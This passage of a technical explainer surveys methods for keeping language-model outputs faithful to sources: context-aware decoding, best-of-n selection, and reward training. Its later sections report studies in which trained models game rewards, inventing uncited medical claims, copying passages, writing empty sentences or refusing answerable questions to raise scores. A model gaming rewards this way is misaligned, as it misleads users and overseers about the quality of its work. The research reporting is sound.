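and rescaling. Tokens that the source makes more likely gain, and the rest lose. At α = 0 nothing changes. The formula has the same form as the mix of trained and reference logits, with λ = 1 + α, so every positive α extrapolates.

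Two real failures illustrate the setting's effect. LLaMA, an open model from Meta, read a document listing Argentina's World Cup wins in 1978, 1986 and 2022, but still answered that Argentina had won two, the correct total before 2022. Llama 3.1, a later model, answered incorrectly when asked who plays Zooey in the film *I Love You, Man*, although the passage it was given contained the words "Rashida Jones as Zooey Rice". The probabilities below are invented, with only two possible first words for each answer.

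| First word of the answer | Without the source | With the source | CAD, α = 0.5 | CAD, α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two (out of date) | 90% | 60% | 38% | 20% |
| Three (correct) | 10% | 40% | 62% | 80% |
| Rashida (correct) | 99.9% | 95% | 72% | 27% |
| Zooey (wrong) | 0.1% | 5% | 28% | 73% |

A higher α helps on the World Cup question but hurts on the film question, because the model already knew the answer to the latter. The source can hardly make "Rashida" more likely, but it makes "Zooey" 50 times as likely just because the name appears in the passage.

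Shi and colleagues used α = 0.5 for summaries and α = 1 for passages that contradict what models have learned. Those passages came from NQ-Swap, a dataset that replaces the answer in each passage with another name or date. A 30-billion-parameter LLaMA gave the passage's answer 9.6 percent of the time with ordinary decoding and 37.7 percent with CAD. CAD also raised its summaries' automatic factuality score from 76.8 to 87.8 on CNN/Daily Mail and from 47.7 to 66.4 on XSum. FLAN-T5, a model trained to follow instructions, gained much less. Its 11-billion-parameter version rose from 73.0 to 77.1 percent on NQ-Swap and fell from 85.5 to 82.5 percent on the unaltered passages.

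The gains on news summaries have not held up well with a stronger model. The experiments that found those gains used nucleus sampling, which leaves more errors to correct than greedy decoding does. *AdaCAD* (Wang, Prasad and colleagues, 2024) used greedy decoding with a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3. At the same α of 0.5, a support checker's score fell slightly on both news datasets, from 91.4 to 91.0 on CNN/Daily Mail and from 85.3 to 84.3 on XSum. The score rose from 76.7 to 83.9 on TofuEval, where the model summarises what a meeting or interview covered on one topic. It rose about twice as much on minor topics (from 61.2 to 73.6) as on main ones (from 81.6 to 87.3).

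### Too much weight on the source

To measure how much CAD harms correct answers, Wang and colleagues asked Llama 3 a set of questions and wrote its own answers into the passages, so that source and model always agreed. Greedy decoding then gave the passage's answer 88.2 percent of the time, but CAD at α = 1 did so only 64.0 percent of the time. On NQ-Swap, by contrast, CAD raised the figure from 51.6 to 79.6 percent. CAD should in theory do almost nothing when source and model agree, but it reshuffled the 20 most likely tokens about as much as when they disagreed.

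Lee and colleagues found the same pattern in models from 2023 to 2025. At α = 1, CAD raised scores by 7.8 points on passages that contradict known facts and lowered them by 2.1 on ordinary ones. At α = 2, the loss on ordinary passages grew to 7.7 points. Some of the answers that CAD made wrong named the wrong thing, as with Zooey Rice. Others claimed that the passage had no answer. For a question about the year the US hockey team won the Olympics, Llama 3.1 gave the correct answer, 1960, without CAD and "not provided" with it.

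In longer texts, weighting the context more heavily can lead a model to copy the source and then invent content. One TofuEval task asked for a summary of what a city council meeting covered about the 2016 fiscal year. CAD copied the clerk's announcement of the item almost word for word, then continued in the style of a transcript, inventing a speech in which a city manager introduced a colleague. Greedy decoding also invented details, but it did write a summary. In translation, *Paying More Attention to Source Context* (2024) reports that raising α from 0.5 to 1 in a similar method made the output ungrammatical because it removed too much of the influence of the words already written.

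A lower fixed setting limits the damage. When Wang and colleagues tuned α separately for five question-answering datasets, the best values were 0.25 and 0.5. Their own method instead sets α at each token using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how much the two sets of probabilities differ on a scale from 0 to 1. This kept accuracy at 86.4 percent where source and model agreed, but reached only 62.8 percent on NQ-Swap, compared with 79.6 percent for CAD.

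*No-Worse Context-Aware Decoding* (Tao and Agrawal, 2026) mostly avoids contrasting the probabilities with and without the source. If the source barely changes the next token and the model is confident without it, the method uses the probabilities without the source. Otherwise, if the model is confident with the source, it uses the probabilities with the source. It uses a CAD-like method for the remaining 1 to 2 percent of tokens. The method is designed to give correct answers, which may not be faithful to the source. When a passage about US–China relations mentioned only an announcement in 1978, the method kept the correct date for the start of normal relations, 1 January 1979, which a strict support checker would mark as unsupported.

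Lee and colleagues instead make two comparisons, one between the full prompt and a prompt that tells the model to ignore the passage, and one between the full prompt and a prompt that contains an unrelated passage. The first comparison matters mainly when the passage conflicts with the answer the model would give without it, so they can give it more weight without harming other answers. The method gained 7.2 points on contradictory passages and 0.8 on ordinary ones, but took about three times as long as ordinary sampling. In the same tests, Tao and Agrawal's method averaged only about 0.2 points better than ordinary sampling.

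### Drawing several outputs and keeping the best

Best-of-n draws n complete outputs and keeps the one that a checker scores highest. Rejection sampling, a related method, keeps drawing until an output passes a test. *Cascade Reward Sampling for Efficient Decoding-Time Alignment* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2024) explains that rejection sampling can reproduce the optimum of reward training exactly. It accepts each output with probability exp(r/β)/M, where M is the largest possible value of exp(r/β), and takes M/Z(x) draws on average. In the earlier example with three possible summaries, this is about 7 draws at β = 0.1 and 79 at β = 0.02, so stronger pressure requires many more draws.

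Best-of-n has a fixed price, n outputs and n checks, and a limit on how far it can move from the reference model:

KL ≤ log n − (n − 1)/n

The formula follows from ranking every possible output by its score, with u as its position from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. A single draw is equally likely to land anywhere in the ranking. The best of n draws has density n·uⁿ⁻¹, and the divergence is the average of log(n·uⁿ⁻¹) under that density, or log n plus (n − 1) times the average of log u. Since log u averages −1/n, the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n. Ties between scores can only make the divergence smaller.

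Best-of-n sampling allows a divergence of at most 1.2 with eight samples and 3.6 with 100. Reward training can go much further. In OpenAI's 2020 experiment, the summariser trained at β = 0.05 reached a divergence of 19, which best-of-n would need about 485 million samples to match. In practice, then, best-of-n can't reach the divergence of 250 at which that experiment produced garbled summaries. But a small divergence doesn't guarantee that best-of-n chooses good outputs, because the choice depends on the checker.

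If 20 percent of a model's outputs are fully supported, the chance that eight samples include at least one of them is 1 − 0.8⁸, or 83 percent. Suppose a checker passes every supported output and wrongly passes 10 percent of the others. Of 100 outputs, it passes 20 supported and 8 unsupported ones, so about 29 percent of the outputs it passes are unsupported (8/28). The table assumes that the selector picks at random among the outputs that pass and that the checker's errors are independent.

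| Samples drawn | At least one is supported | At least one passes | The chosen one is supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 28% | 20% |
| 4 | 59% | 73% | 52% |
| 8 | 83% | 93% | 66% |
| 32 | 99.9% | 100% | 71% |

More samples make it more likely that something passes, but they can't raise the share of passing outputs that are supported. The last column therefore never rises above 71 percent. Real checkers are worse than this one. With the error rates that Hobbs and Hinson measured for two commercial checkers, about 60 percent of the passing outputs would be unsupported. Errors also tend to repeat. If a model usually adds the same wrong title to a name and the checker usually accepts it, drawing more samples helps little.

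### How more samples can make the choice worse

Most checkers return a graded score instead of a yes or no. The selector then takes the highest score of all, and a large n gives it more chances to find an output that the checker badly overrates. Suppose again that 20 percent of outputs are supported and score between 0.80 and 0.95. Nearly all the unsupported ones score lower, but 0.5 percent of all outputs contain an error that the checker misses and score 0.97. The selector makes a good choice if the sample has at least one supported output and none of the overrated ones, which happens with probability

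0.995ⁿ − 0.795ⁿ

This is 80 percent with 8 samples and peaks at 90 percent with about 17. It then falls to 61 percent with 100 samples and 8 percent with 500, even though the average score of the chosen output keeps rising. Reward training produced the same rise and fall in OpenAI's 2020 summariser, but here the model itself is unchanged.

Early attempts at selection had this problem even with few candidates. Wan and colleagues report that when Falke and colleagues re-ranked summaries with entailment models in 2019, their best-ranking model put 3 percent more unfaithful summaries in first place. The entailment models transferred poorly to summaries and relied partly on matching words. Wan and colleagues also found that ranking by a single metric often raised scores on that metric but lowered them on others, so they combined four metrics and used human judgements to set the weights.

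Using a combination of four metrics to choose among ten summaries from beam search raised the share of XSum summaries that raters found free of errors from 43.5 to 49.5 percent. One of the four metrics rose by 17 points, nearly three times as much. Candidates from one beam search usually resemble each other, which limits how much selection can help. Re-ranking improved translations far more, probably because many of the original errors there arose by chance during sampling.

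A checker can also be used earlier, while the summary is being written. The lookahead method from Wan and colleagues completes the summary for each promising next word, scores the result against the article and uses that score to pick the word. This raised the share of error-free summaries on XSum to 56.5 percent, and raters also found these summaries the most informative of the five kinds they compared. Each summary took about 3 seconds, compared with 0.4 for greedy decoding.

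### Choosing sentences instead of whole summaries

Best-of-n accepts or rejects whole summaries, so it discards a summary's two good sentences if the third is bad. In *Decoupling Generation and Selection for Budget-Constrained Faithful Summarization*, Wang, Wang and Xu (2026) select individual sentences instead. Their method has a model write 12 summaries of the same text, splits them into sentences and removes duplicates. It scores each sentence for relevance, based on word overlap with the source, and for support, using MiniCheck. A selector then picks three sentences that score well without repeating each other, and puts them in the order the source covers their content.

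In the earlier example, each sentence has a 58.5 percent chance of being supported, so a three-sentence summary is fully supported 20 percent of the time. Eight such summaries have an 83 percent chance of including at least one that is fully supported, while their 24 sentences almost certainly include at least three that are supported. With the same 10 percent error rate applied to sentences, about 93 percent of those that pass are supported. Three passing sentences are therefore all supported 81 percent of the time, compared with a ceiling of 71 percent for whole summaries.

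MiniCheck was used for both selection and grading, as BLASER was in the translation study, but four checkers not used in selection also graded the results. The table shows how each score changed when an 8-billion-parameter Llama model's summaries came from the selector instead of directly from the model. The Multi-News task is to summarize several articles about one event.

| Checker | CNN/Daily Mail | Multi-News |
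|---|---|---|
| MiniCheck (also used to select) | +11.6 | +22.7 |
| FactCC | +4.8 | +15.4 |
| AlignScore | +4.5 | +13.5 |
| FactKB | no clear change | +7.3 |
| FaithLens | no clear change | +26.6 |

On CNN/Daily Mail, MiniCheck's gain was more than twice as large as any other checker's, so much of it probably comes from sentences that MiniCheck overrates. On Multi-News, all five scores rose substantially, and the improvement looks real. In a blind comparison of 100 pairs from CNN/Daily Mail, with only one judge per pair, people preferred the selected summaries in 61 cases and the direct ones in 26. They rated the selected summaries higher for consistency with the article and slightly lower for coherence, as expected when sentences from different drafts are joined.

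Going from 8 to 12 drafts raised MiniCheck's score for the Llama model by 2 points on CNN/Daily Mail and nearly 4 on Multi-News, and AlignScore rose too. These results don't yet show the decline that graded scores can cause, but 12 drafts are too few to rule it out.

### Whether selection favours short or copied outputs

Selecting among whole outputs favours short ones when one unsupported sentence is enough to reject an output. Suppose each sentence has an 80 percent chance of being supported, and half of the samples have one sentence and half have three. Then 80 percent of the short outputs and 51 percent of the long ones are fully supported, so short outputs make up 61 percent of the fully supported ones. Wang and colleagues avoid this by always producing three sentences. With BART on CNN/Daily Mail, the selected summaries averaged 63 words, compared with 53 for direct summaries of at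 most three sentences. On Multi-News, with a different model, the lengths were about equal.

Copying is harder to rule out. Wang and colleagues report no copy rate, and their relevance score favors words shared with the source. Support checkers also tend to underrate heavy paraphrase, so selecting outputs with them favors copying too. Wan and colleagues measured copying on 200 XSum articles and found that their more faithful summaries were also more extractive. But compared with beam search, lookahead raised the share of error-free summaries by 30 percent and lowered the score for new wording by only 7 percent.

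How much selection increases copying depends on how often the model copies in the first place. In the example with three possible summaries, the best of 8 draws is a copy 8 percent of the time, and the best of 100 is a copy 63 percent of the time. A developer who wants rephrased text can include rephrasing in the score. When Wan and colleagues added a measure of new wording to their lookahead method, the summaries became more abstractive and slightly less faithful.

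## Rewards for correct answers: training that can weaken support from the source

For many questions, a developer already has the correct answer, and rewarding a model for matching it is simpler than checking every sentence against a source. But this reward does not depend on the source. A model that recalls the answer and invents a justification gets the same reward as one that finds the answer in the passages. Training on correct answers alone can make a model right more often while its explanations become less well supported by the source.

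### A medical agent trained on answers alone

Chen, Zhang and Cai (2026) studied this in *MedAgent-R1* with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that runs its own searches before answering medical questions. It can search clinical guidelines and drug labels, a database of medical relationships, and research paper abstracts. It then writes a summary of the evidence, in which every claim should cite a numbered search result, and gives a final answer.

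The model first learned to imitate 38,000 worked examples from larger models. Chen and colleagues kept only those with a correct answer and a summary that an entailment model judged to be well supported, so this supervised model already tended to produce both. They then ran 1,000 steps of reinforcement learning on 12,000 other questions. The model made eight attempts at each question, and training made the attempts that scored above the group's average more likely. In the answer-only version, an attempt earned 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. The KL penalty had a weight of just 0.001.

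GPT-5.5 graded the results, scoring five qualities from 0 to 5 and checking each claim in the summaries for 800 questions. Chen and colleagues count a claim as fabricated if it has no citation or if none of the results it cites supports it, so a claim without a citation counts as fabricated even if it is true. They also measured how much the claims overlapped with those physicians thought a supported answer should contain.

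| Measure | Supervised model | Answer-only reward | Reward that includes support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 69.6% | 74.6% | 75.1% |
| Fabricated claims | 16.5% | 31.8% | 4.7% |
| Overlap with physicians' claims (0–100) | 65.1 | 58.7 | 82.6 |
| Medical correctness | 3.78 | 4.38 | 4.35 |
| Relevance | 3.55 | 3.85 | 4.18 |
| Factual support | 3.25 | 2.82 | 4.55 |
| Consistency | 3.42 | 4.20 | 4.42 |
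| Avoiding overclaiming | 3.10 | 3.00 | 4.40 |
| Average of the five qualities | 3.42 | 3.65 | 4.38 |

The answer-only reward lowered factual support by 0.43 points, but the average score rose from 3.42 to 3.65 because correctness, relevance and consistency gained a combined 1.68 points while the other two measures lost a combined 0.53. A developer who watched only the average would have thought the model was improving on every measure.

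During answer-only training, accuracy rose while the support score fell steadily. When the reward included support, both rose and levelled off at about step 800. Chen and colleagues used only one KL weight, so these curves show the effect of longer training, not of a lower β. But a model generally moves further from its reference model as training goes on, and here the extra distance came with less support. A 14-billion-parameter model showed the same pattern, with fabricated claims rising from 15.2 to 30.5 percent under the answer-only reward.

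In one example, both trained models recommended metformin and empagliflozin for a man with type 2 diabetes who had had a heart attack. The answer-only model ran a single search, which returned a guideline. It then stated, without a citation, that drugs like empagliflozin had reduced major cardiovascular events by 38 percent in a trial. The trial actually found a 14 percent reduction in these events and a 38 percent reduction in cardiovascular deaths. The answer-only reward still gave this attempt full marks because the recommendation was correct.

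The measurements are more independent than those in Tang and colleagues' translation study, because the entailment model that supplied the reward did not grade the results. Gemini 3.1 Pro, used as a second judge, put the answer-only model's fabrication rate at 32.5 percent. This rate counts missing and wrong citations together, so a model that only forgot to cite would score just as badly. Two physicians checked 300 claims that did have citations. They rejected 29.9 percent of the answer-only model's claims and 5.2 percent of those from the model rewarded for support, so missing citations can't explain the whole gap. The sample deliberately included extra claims that GPT-5.5 had flagged, so its percentages do not apply to all claims.

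### Why support declines

Suppose all eight attempts at a question reach the right answer, four by using the search results and four from memory. Each gets a reward of 1, which equals the group's average, so training favours neither kind. The relative odds of the two kinds also stay the same at every β under the formula for the optimum.

Rewarding correct answers equally, whether or not the source supports them, allows support to decline but does not cause the decline. Answers from memory must also have some advantage, such as being right more often. If half of the attempts use the search results and are right 60 percent of the time, and the other half use memory and are right 80 percent of the time, then 30 percent of all attempts are right using the source and 40 percent are right using memory. Training that keeps only the right answers raises the share from memory from 50 to 57 percent.

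Memory could plausibly have such an advantage on exam questions, which often test well-known facts. Using the source takes more steps, since the model has to search for the right thing, receive a relevant passage and read it correctly. Chen and colleagues argue that recalling the answer and adding superficial citations is an easier way to get the reward. They expect the problem to be smaller for rare diseases and new drug interactions, where memory helps less.

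To see whether the models used what they found, Chen and colleagues replaced the search results with results for unrelated questions:

| Model | Correct with its own results | Correct with unrelated results | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 69.6% | 61.3% | 8.4 |
| Answer-only reward | 74.6% | 69.4% | 5.2 |
| Reward that includes support | 75.1% | 58.5% | 16.6 |

The answer-only model hardly needed its search results. The sizes of the drops are slightly uncertain, because the figures for normal searches match those for the full benchmarks, while the other figures come from the sample of 800 questions. But the difference should be small, because that sample draws equally on the same four benchmarks.

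When the search results in the test were useless, the answer-only model's accuracy was 11 points higher than that of the model rewarded for support. Someone who only wants the right answer from an unreliable search tool might prefer the answer-only model, but a doctor who needs to check the reasons before prescribing a drug would not.

### Making credit depend on support

Chen and colleagues' full reward gives credit for a correct answer only if the evidence summary passes a support check. With C = 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, it is

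reward = C × G + 0.5 × S + 0.2 × V − 0.1 × min(T/8, 1)

If every claim scores above 0.7, the support score S is the average probability that the cited results entail the claims. Otherwise, S is −0.5. The gate G is 1 when S is positive and 0 otherwise. V is the share of searches that returned something relevant, and T is the number of searches.

With three relevant searches and an average support of 0.9, a correct answer earns a reward of about 1.61 and a wrong one 0.61. A correct answer after one relevant search, with an unsupported claim in the summary, earns −0.06. A wrong answer with well-supported reasons can therefore earn more than a correct answer without them. Some developers may find this hard to accept, but rewarding answers this way did not reduce accuracy in these experiments.

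Removing the gate but keeping S in the reward raised the share of fabricated claims from 4.7 percent to 12.8 percent. Removing both raised it to 28.5 percent, so rewarding relevant searches alone did little to make the model use the results.

Raising the weight on S from 0.5 to 1 increased the overlap with physicians' claims from 82.6 to 86.2, but accuracy fell from 75.1 to 74.1 percent and the model began to hedge. At the chosen weight, the model's wording was only a little closer to the search results than the supervised model's. On a scale where 1 means identical text, its overlap with the search results was 0.34, compared with 0.31 for the supervised model before reinforcement learning and 0.26 for the model trained with the answer-only reward.

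### Unsupported steps behind correct answers

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and these steps can also contain unsupported content. Nie, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps*, examined models with 0.6 to 1.7 billion parameters that answered questions about a passage. Before further training, 67.4 percent of one model's answers to questions about news articles were faithful, but only 6 percent of its chains of reasoning were free of unfaithful sentences. Counting only the steps that mattered most to the answer raised the second figure to 39.1 percent.

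Nie and colleagues then trained this model, a 1.5-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, rewarding only correct answers. During training, its answers became more faithful but its reasoning became less faithful. They attribute this to the same mechanism as in the medical study: a correct answer earns full reward whatever steps precede it, so training reinforces the unsupported steps along with the answer.

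Their alternative, FaithRL, uses a support checker to score each sentence of the reasoning when the answer is correct. When the checker finds an unsupported sentence, the model also writes a second version that continues from just before it. Averages over five datasets show that the effect on final answers varied from model to model:

| Model | Faithful answers before | After answer-only reward | After FaithRL |
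|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, 1.5B | 66.2% | 77.3% | 79.8% |
| Qwen3, 0.6B | 81.3% | 80.0% | 83.5% |
| Qwen3, 1.7B | 90.1% | 81.8% | 91.5% |

The answer-only reward made the DeepSeek model's answers more faithful and the larger Qwen model's answers less faithful, while the smallest model barely changed. Although the training rewarded correct answers, the DeepSeek model's answers matched the correct ones less well afterward, with word overlap falling from 44.9 to 38.7. The finding that reasoning became less faithful during answer-only training is based on curves for the DeepSeek model and one dataset, so it is less certain than the medical result.

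Nie and colleagues also argue that unsupported steps are dangerous even when the answer is right. They had GPT-5.2 write new questions based on the original models' unsupported steps. The DeepSeek model answered these questions faithfully 40.5 percent of the time before training, 52.9 percent after training with the answer-only reward and 65.5 percent after FaithRL. Answer-only training improved this score too, so the test does little to show that such training made the model more fragile. But the questions targeted the original model's mistakes, which gave any retrained model an advantage.

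Whether the reader sees the steps also matters. A user who reads only a short, correct answer may never see the unsupported reasoning behind it. In the medical study, however, the unsupported claims were in the evidence summary, which is meant for clinicians to check.

Rewarding helpfulness can also increase false claims. In *FLAME*, Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024) trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model to prefer answers that followed instructions well. Its biographies became longer, and the average number of correct facts rose from 21.1 to 24.6, but the number of false claims rose faster, from 26.8 to 35.0. The model wrote these biographies from memory rather than from a source, so the result concerns factuality, not faithfulness.

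### Where current models stand

FACTS Grounding, a benchmark from Google, tests whether models can write long answers, summaries and rewrites using only a given document of up to 32,000 tokens. In Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *The FACTS Leaderboard*, two judges, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5, decide whether the document or the request supports every claim that needs support. They also reject responses that do not properly address the request, such as vague one-line summaries. The score is the average share of responses that pass. Some of the results from December 2025:

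| Model | FACTS Grounding score |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 69.9 |
| GPT-5 | 69.6 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 69.0 |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 62.1 |
| Grok 4 | 54.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 45.6 |
| o3 | 36.2 |
| o4-mini | 29.3 |

Even the best model therefore failed on about a quarter of its responses, but the judges make many errors. Cheng and colleagues tested them on 320 responses that people had labelled. The published precision and recall imply that Gemini 2.5 Flash caught about half of the unsupported responses and wrongly rejected 17 percent of the supported ones, while GPT-5 caught about two-thirds and wrongly rejected 27 percent. Models also tend to favour their own outputs. Using judges from two companies reduces that bias, but the four highest scores in December 2025 all went to models from those two companies.

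Vectara's leaderboard measures something narrower. Vectara asks models to summarise over 7,700 articles in at most a fifth of their original length, using only the text provided. Its own checker scores each summary from 0 to 1, and any summary below 0.5 counts as hallucinated. The leaderboard lists refusals separately and does not count them towards the hallucination rate. Vectara sells the checker and a tool for correcting hallucinations, so it has a commercial interest in the problem.

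When Vectara launched this version in late 2025, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had the lowest rate, at 3.3 percent, while the newly released Gemini 3 Pro was at 13.6 percent. By March 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro was at 10.4 percent and Claude Sonnet 4.6 at 10.6 percent, according to the blog Intelligibberish. Hobbs and Hinson cite October 2026 figures of 6.5 to 19.2 percent for the latest releases from four leading companies, which show no clear improvement.

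### Do reasoning models do worse?

Several comparisons suggest that reasoning models are more likely to make claims their source doesn't support. On FACTS Grounding, OpenAI's reasoning models o3 and o4-mini scored 9 and 16 points below GPT-4.1, which answers without a separate reasoning stage. When Vectara launched its new leaderboard, the reasoning models GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Grok 4 and DeepSeek-R1 all had hallucination rates above 10 percent, while DeepSeek-V3.2's rate was close to the lowest.

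Other results favour reasoning models. GPT-5 scored 24 points above GPT-4.1 on FACTS Grounding, and Gemini 2.5 Pro, another reasoning model, came first. GPT-4.1 ranked twelfth of 15 on FACTS Grounding, but on Vectara's leaderboard in October 2026 it had a lower hallucination rate than any of the four companies' latest releases. Scoring differences may explain part of this discrepancy, because FACTS Grounding fails a response that leaves out what the user asked for, whereas Vectara's rate does not penalise a short summary that omits important points.

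The leaderboards cannot show whether answer-only rewards caused the weak results of some reasoning models. Developers often train reasoning on problems with checkable answers, but models such as o3 and GPT-4.1 may differ in size, training data, rewards and answer length as well as in reasoning. Switching reasoning on and off in a single model would remove most of these differences, but it would measure the effect of writing out steps, because both settings would share the same training.

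To isolate the effect of alignment strength, a researcher would have to train copies of one model on the same data and reward, changing only the KL weight, β. Chen and colleagues' experiment has a similar design but varies the reward instead. Leaderboards don't isolate the effect because they compare finished products, and companies rarely publish the rewards or KL weights they used.

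## Answers from retrieved passages: a faithfulness reward met by copying

When a model answers a question from retrieved passages, a developer can reward it for the share of its sentences that the passages support. Pham and colleagues trained models on this reward and found that the models could increase it without writing better sentences. One model nearly doubled its copying and cut its answers to a fifth of their previous length. The model had been asked for a complete answer in its own words, so this is a clearer case of reward hacking than that of OpenAI's 2019 summarisers, whose labellers had no instructions about copying.

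### Why copying raises the reward

Pham and colleagues count a sentence as copied if at least half of its words lie in runs of five or more words that also occur in the passages. They call all other sentences authored, meaning that the model wrote them itself. Suppose an answer has n sentences, of which n_c are copied. Let s_c be the share of copied sentences that the checker accepts, and s_a the share of authored sentences that it accepts. The answer then has n_c × s_c + (n − n_c) × s_a supported sentences. Dividing by n, and writing ρ for the copied share n_c/n, gives the reward:

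R = ρ × s_c + (1 − ρ) × s_a = s_a + ρ(s_c − s_a)

If the checker accepts 80 percent of authored sentences and 95 percent of copied ones, an answer with 40 percent of its sentences copied receives a reward of 0.80 + 0.4 × 0.15 = 0.86. Copying 70 percent raises the reward to 0.905, even though the authored sentences are no more reliable.

The actual gap between authored and copied sentences is of a similar size. Qwen3.5-9B, an open model with 9 billion parameters, answered questions from two datasets. On ASQA, which has factual questions that need long answers, the checker rejected 15.3 percent of authored sentences and 4.2 percent of copied ones. On ELI5, which has requests for simple explanations, it rejected 23.9 percent and 3.0 percent. Two checkers not used in the training found the same gap in all but one comparison, and the human labels in RAGTruth also show it, so most of the gap reflects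 real errors.

The gap can favour copying even without training. When Pham and colleagues used best-of-n selection, sampling eight answers to each question and keeping the one that a support checker scored highest, copying increased for every model and dataset they tried.

The checker also accepted authored sentences more often when they stayed close to the source. It accepted 91.4 percent of the third that most resembled a passage sentence and 74.8 percent of the third that least resembled one. Some of that gap may reflect a real difference in faithfulness, since a close paraphrase leaves less room for error.

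### How GRPO assigns credit

Pham and colleagues trained the models with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), an algorithm that *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematical reasoning. The model writes a group of answers to the same question, eight in this case, and the algorithm gives each answer an advantage:

A = (R − μ)/σ

Here μ is the group's average reward and σ its standard deviation. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. As Lambert explains, the advantage depends entirely on how an answer compares with the others written for the same prompt. Every token in an answer gets the same advantage.

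Suppose a group contains two answers with three sentences each. The first has two supported authored sentences and one copied sentence, so its reward is 1. The second has two supported authored sentences and one unsupported sentence, so its reward is 2/3. The average reward is 5/6 and the standard deviation is 1/6, which gives the first answer an advantage of +1 and the second −1. Training therefore makes the copied sentence more likely and the second answer's two supported sentences less likely. Deleting the unsupported sentence would raise the second answer's reward to 1, so writing less can also increase the reward.

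The same thing happened with real samples. Pham and colleagues looked at sentences in answers whose reward differed from the group average. GRPO would make 72.0 percent of the copied sentences more likely and 75.5 percent of the supported authored ones, so it barely distinguishes between the two.

### What the training did

The table shows results for Qwen3.5-9B on ASQA. Copy share is the percentage of an answer's words in matches of five or more words. Empty sentences are supported authored sentences that the checker would also accept given only the question, such as "The song was released" in reply to a question about a song. Exact match is the percentage of the dataset's short correct answers that appear in the model's text.

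| Training | Reward | Copy share | Words | Empty | Refusals | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.1 | 38.8 | 74 | 21.5 | 6.1 | 45.5 |
| GRPO | 98.9 | 72.8 | 14 | 18.1 | 0.0 | 27.6 |
| GRPO with KL penalty | 92.3 | 39.2 | 60 | 28.5 | 14.7 | 41.8 |
| GRPO with KL and copy penalties | 92.0 | 11.8 | 37 | 67.4 | 64.5 | 20.2 |

Plain GRPO raised the reward almost to its maximum, but exact match, which measures the correct information in the answers, fell by about two-fifths. After training, 81 percent of the answers contained no sentence that the model had written itself.

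At the original error rates, an answer made entirely of copied sentences would score about 95.8, so copying alone cannot explain a reward of 98.9. The rest must have come from choosing sentences less likely to contain errors, which is easier in a shorter answer. The reward is the percentage of sentences that are supported, so an answer consisting of one supported sentence scores as high as an answer with five, while a five-sentence answer with one error scores only 80.

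Llama-3.1-8B reached an even higher reward, 99.8, but not by copying. Its copy share fell from 45.5 to 4.6 percent, and its answers shrank from 24 words to 8. Its most frequent sentences were "A film was made." and "A song was released." Exact match fell from 35.2 to 0.5 percent. Copying would have raised this model's reward too, but empty sentences were evidently easier to find or safer. These are single training runs, so another run might have turned out differently.

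Copying also increased when direct preference optimisation (DPO) was used instead of GRPO. DPO trains on fixed pairs of better and worse answers, much like the translation training. When the better answer was the one with the higher reward, Qwen's copy share rose to 53.4 percent. It still rose to 44.9 percent when the two answers in each pair copied almost equally. Training a model to prefer well-supported answers seems to make it copy more of the passages' wording, even when the training pairs don't directly favour copying.

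### What the penalties changed

With the KL penalty, copying on ASQA stayed at its original level, but refusals more than doubled and answers became shorter. Pham and colleagues treat the extra refusals as another form of reward hacking. That seems too harsh, because the prompt told the model to say so if the passages did not contain the answer. Gemma-4-31B, the language model used as a judge, found the answer in the passages for about 70 percent of the ASQA questions. Across all models and datasets, 79 percent of the refusals after training with the KL penalty were for questions that the passages did not answer, so many of the new refusals were probably correct.

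The copy penalty is harder to defend. It subtracts λ times the copy share from the reward, with λ set to the gap s_c − s_a, or 0.071 for this model. This roughly cancels the term ρ(s_c − s_a) in the reward formula and leaves s_a, so copying should no longer raise the reward. But a model can raise s_a by refusing to answer, since a sentence like "The passages do not contain the answer" copies nothing. The checker must have accepted most refusals, because the average reward was 92.0 even though 64.5 percent of the answers were refusals. The passages held the answer to about 70 percent of the questions, so more than half of the refusals were wrong.

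The effects also varied between models. These figures are averages over five datasets, three of which played no part in the training:

| Model | Copy share before | With KL penalty | With both penalties | Refusals before | With KL penalty | With both penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 28.1 | 27.2 | 6.2 | 4.9 | 23.3 | 79.7 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 29.8 | 22.7 | 19.7 | 5.3 | 43.9 | 28.1 |
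| Llama-3.1-8B | 38.0 | 41.3 | 15.5 | 4.7 | 4.0 | 7.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 40.3 | 49.4 | 18.9 | 4.3 | 3.2 | 7.5 |

With the KL penalty alone, the Qwen models refused much more often and the Llama models copied more. Adding the copy penalty reduced copying in all four models, but the Llama models hardly refused more often. Instead, their answers became about a quarter shorter, and exact match on ASQA fell by 7 to 9 points.

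### Would a different KL weight have helped?

The paper's appendix reports only two KL weights, 0.04, which is GRPO's default, and 0, which is plain GRPO. Pham and colleagues didn't run larger weights because they argue from the formula for the optimum that none would prevent copying. An intermediate strength could still be useful, as the three-summary example showed.

The formula also applies less directly to GRPO than the argument implies, because GRPO divides rewards by σ, their standard deviation within a group. When σ is 0.1, this magnifies differences in reward tenfold, so a KL weight of 0.04 has roughly the effect that 0.004 would have with the original reward. The effective alignment strength is therefore higher than it would be with the same weight and undivided rewards, and it changes from question to question.

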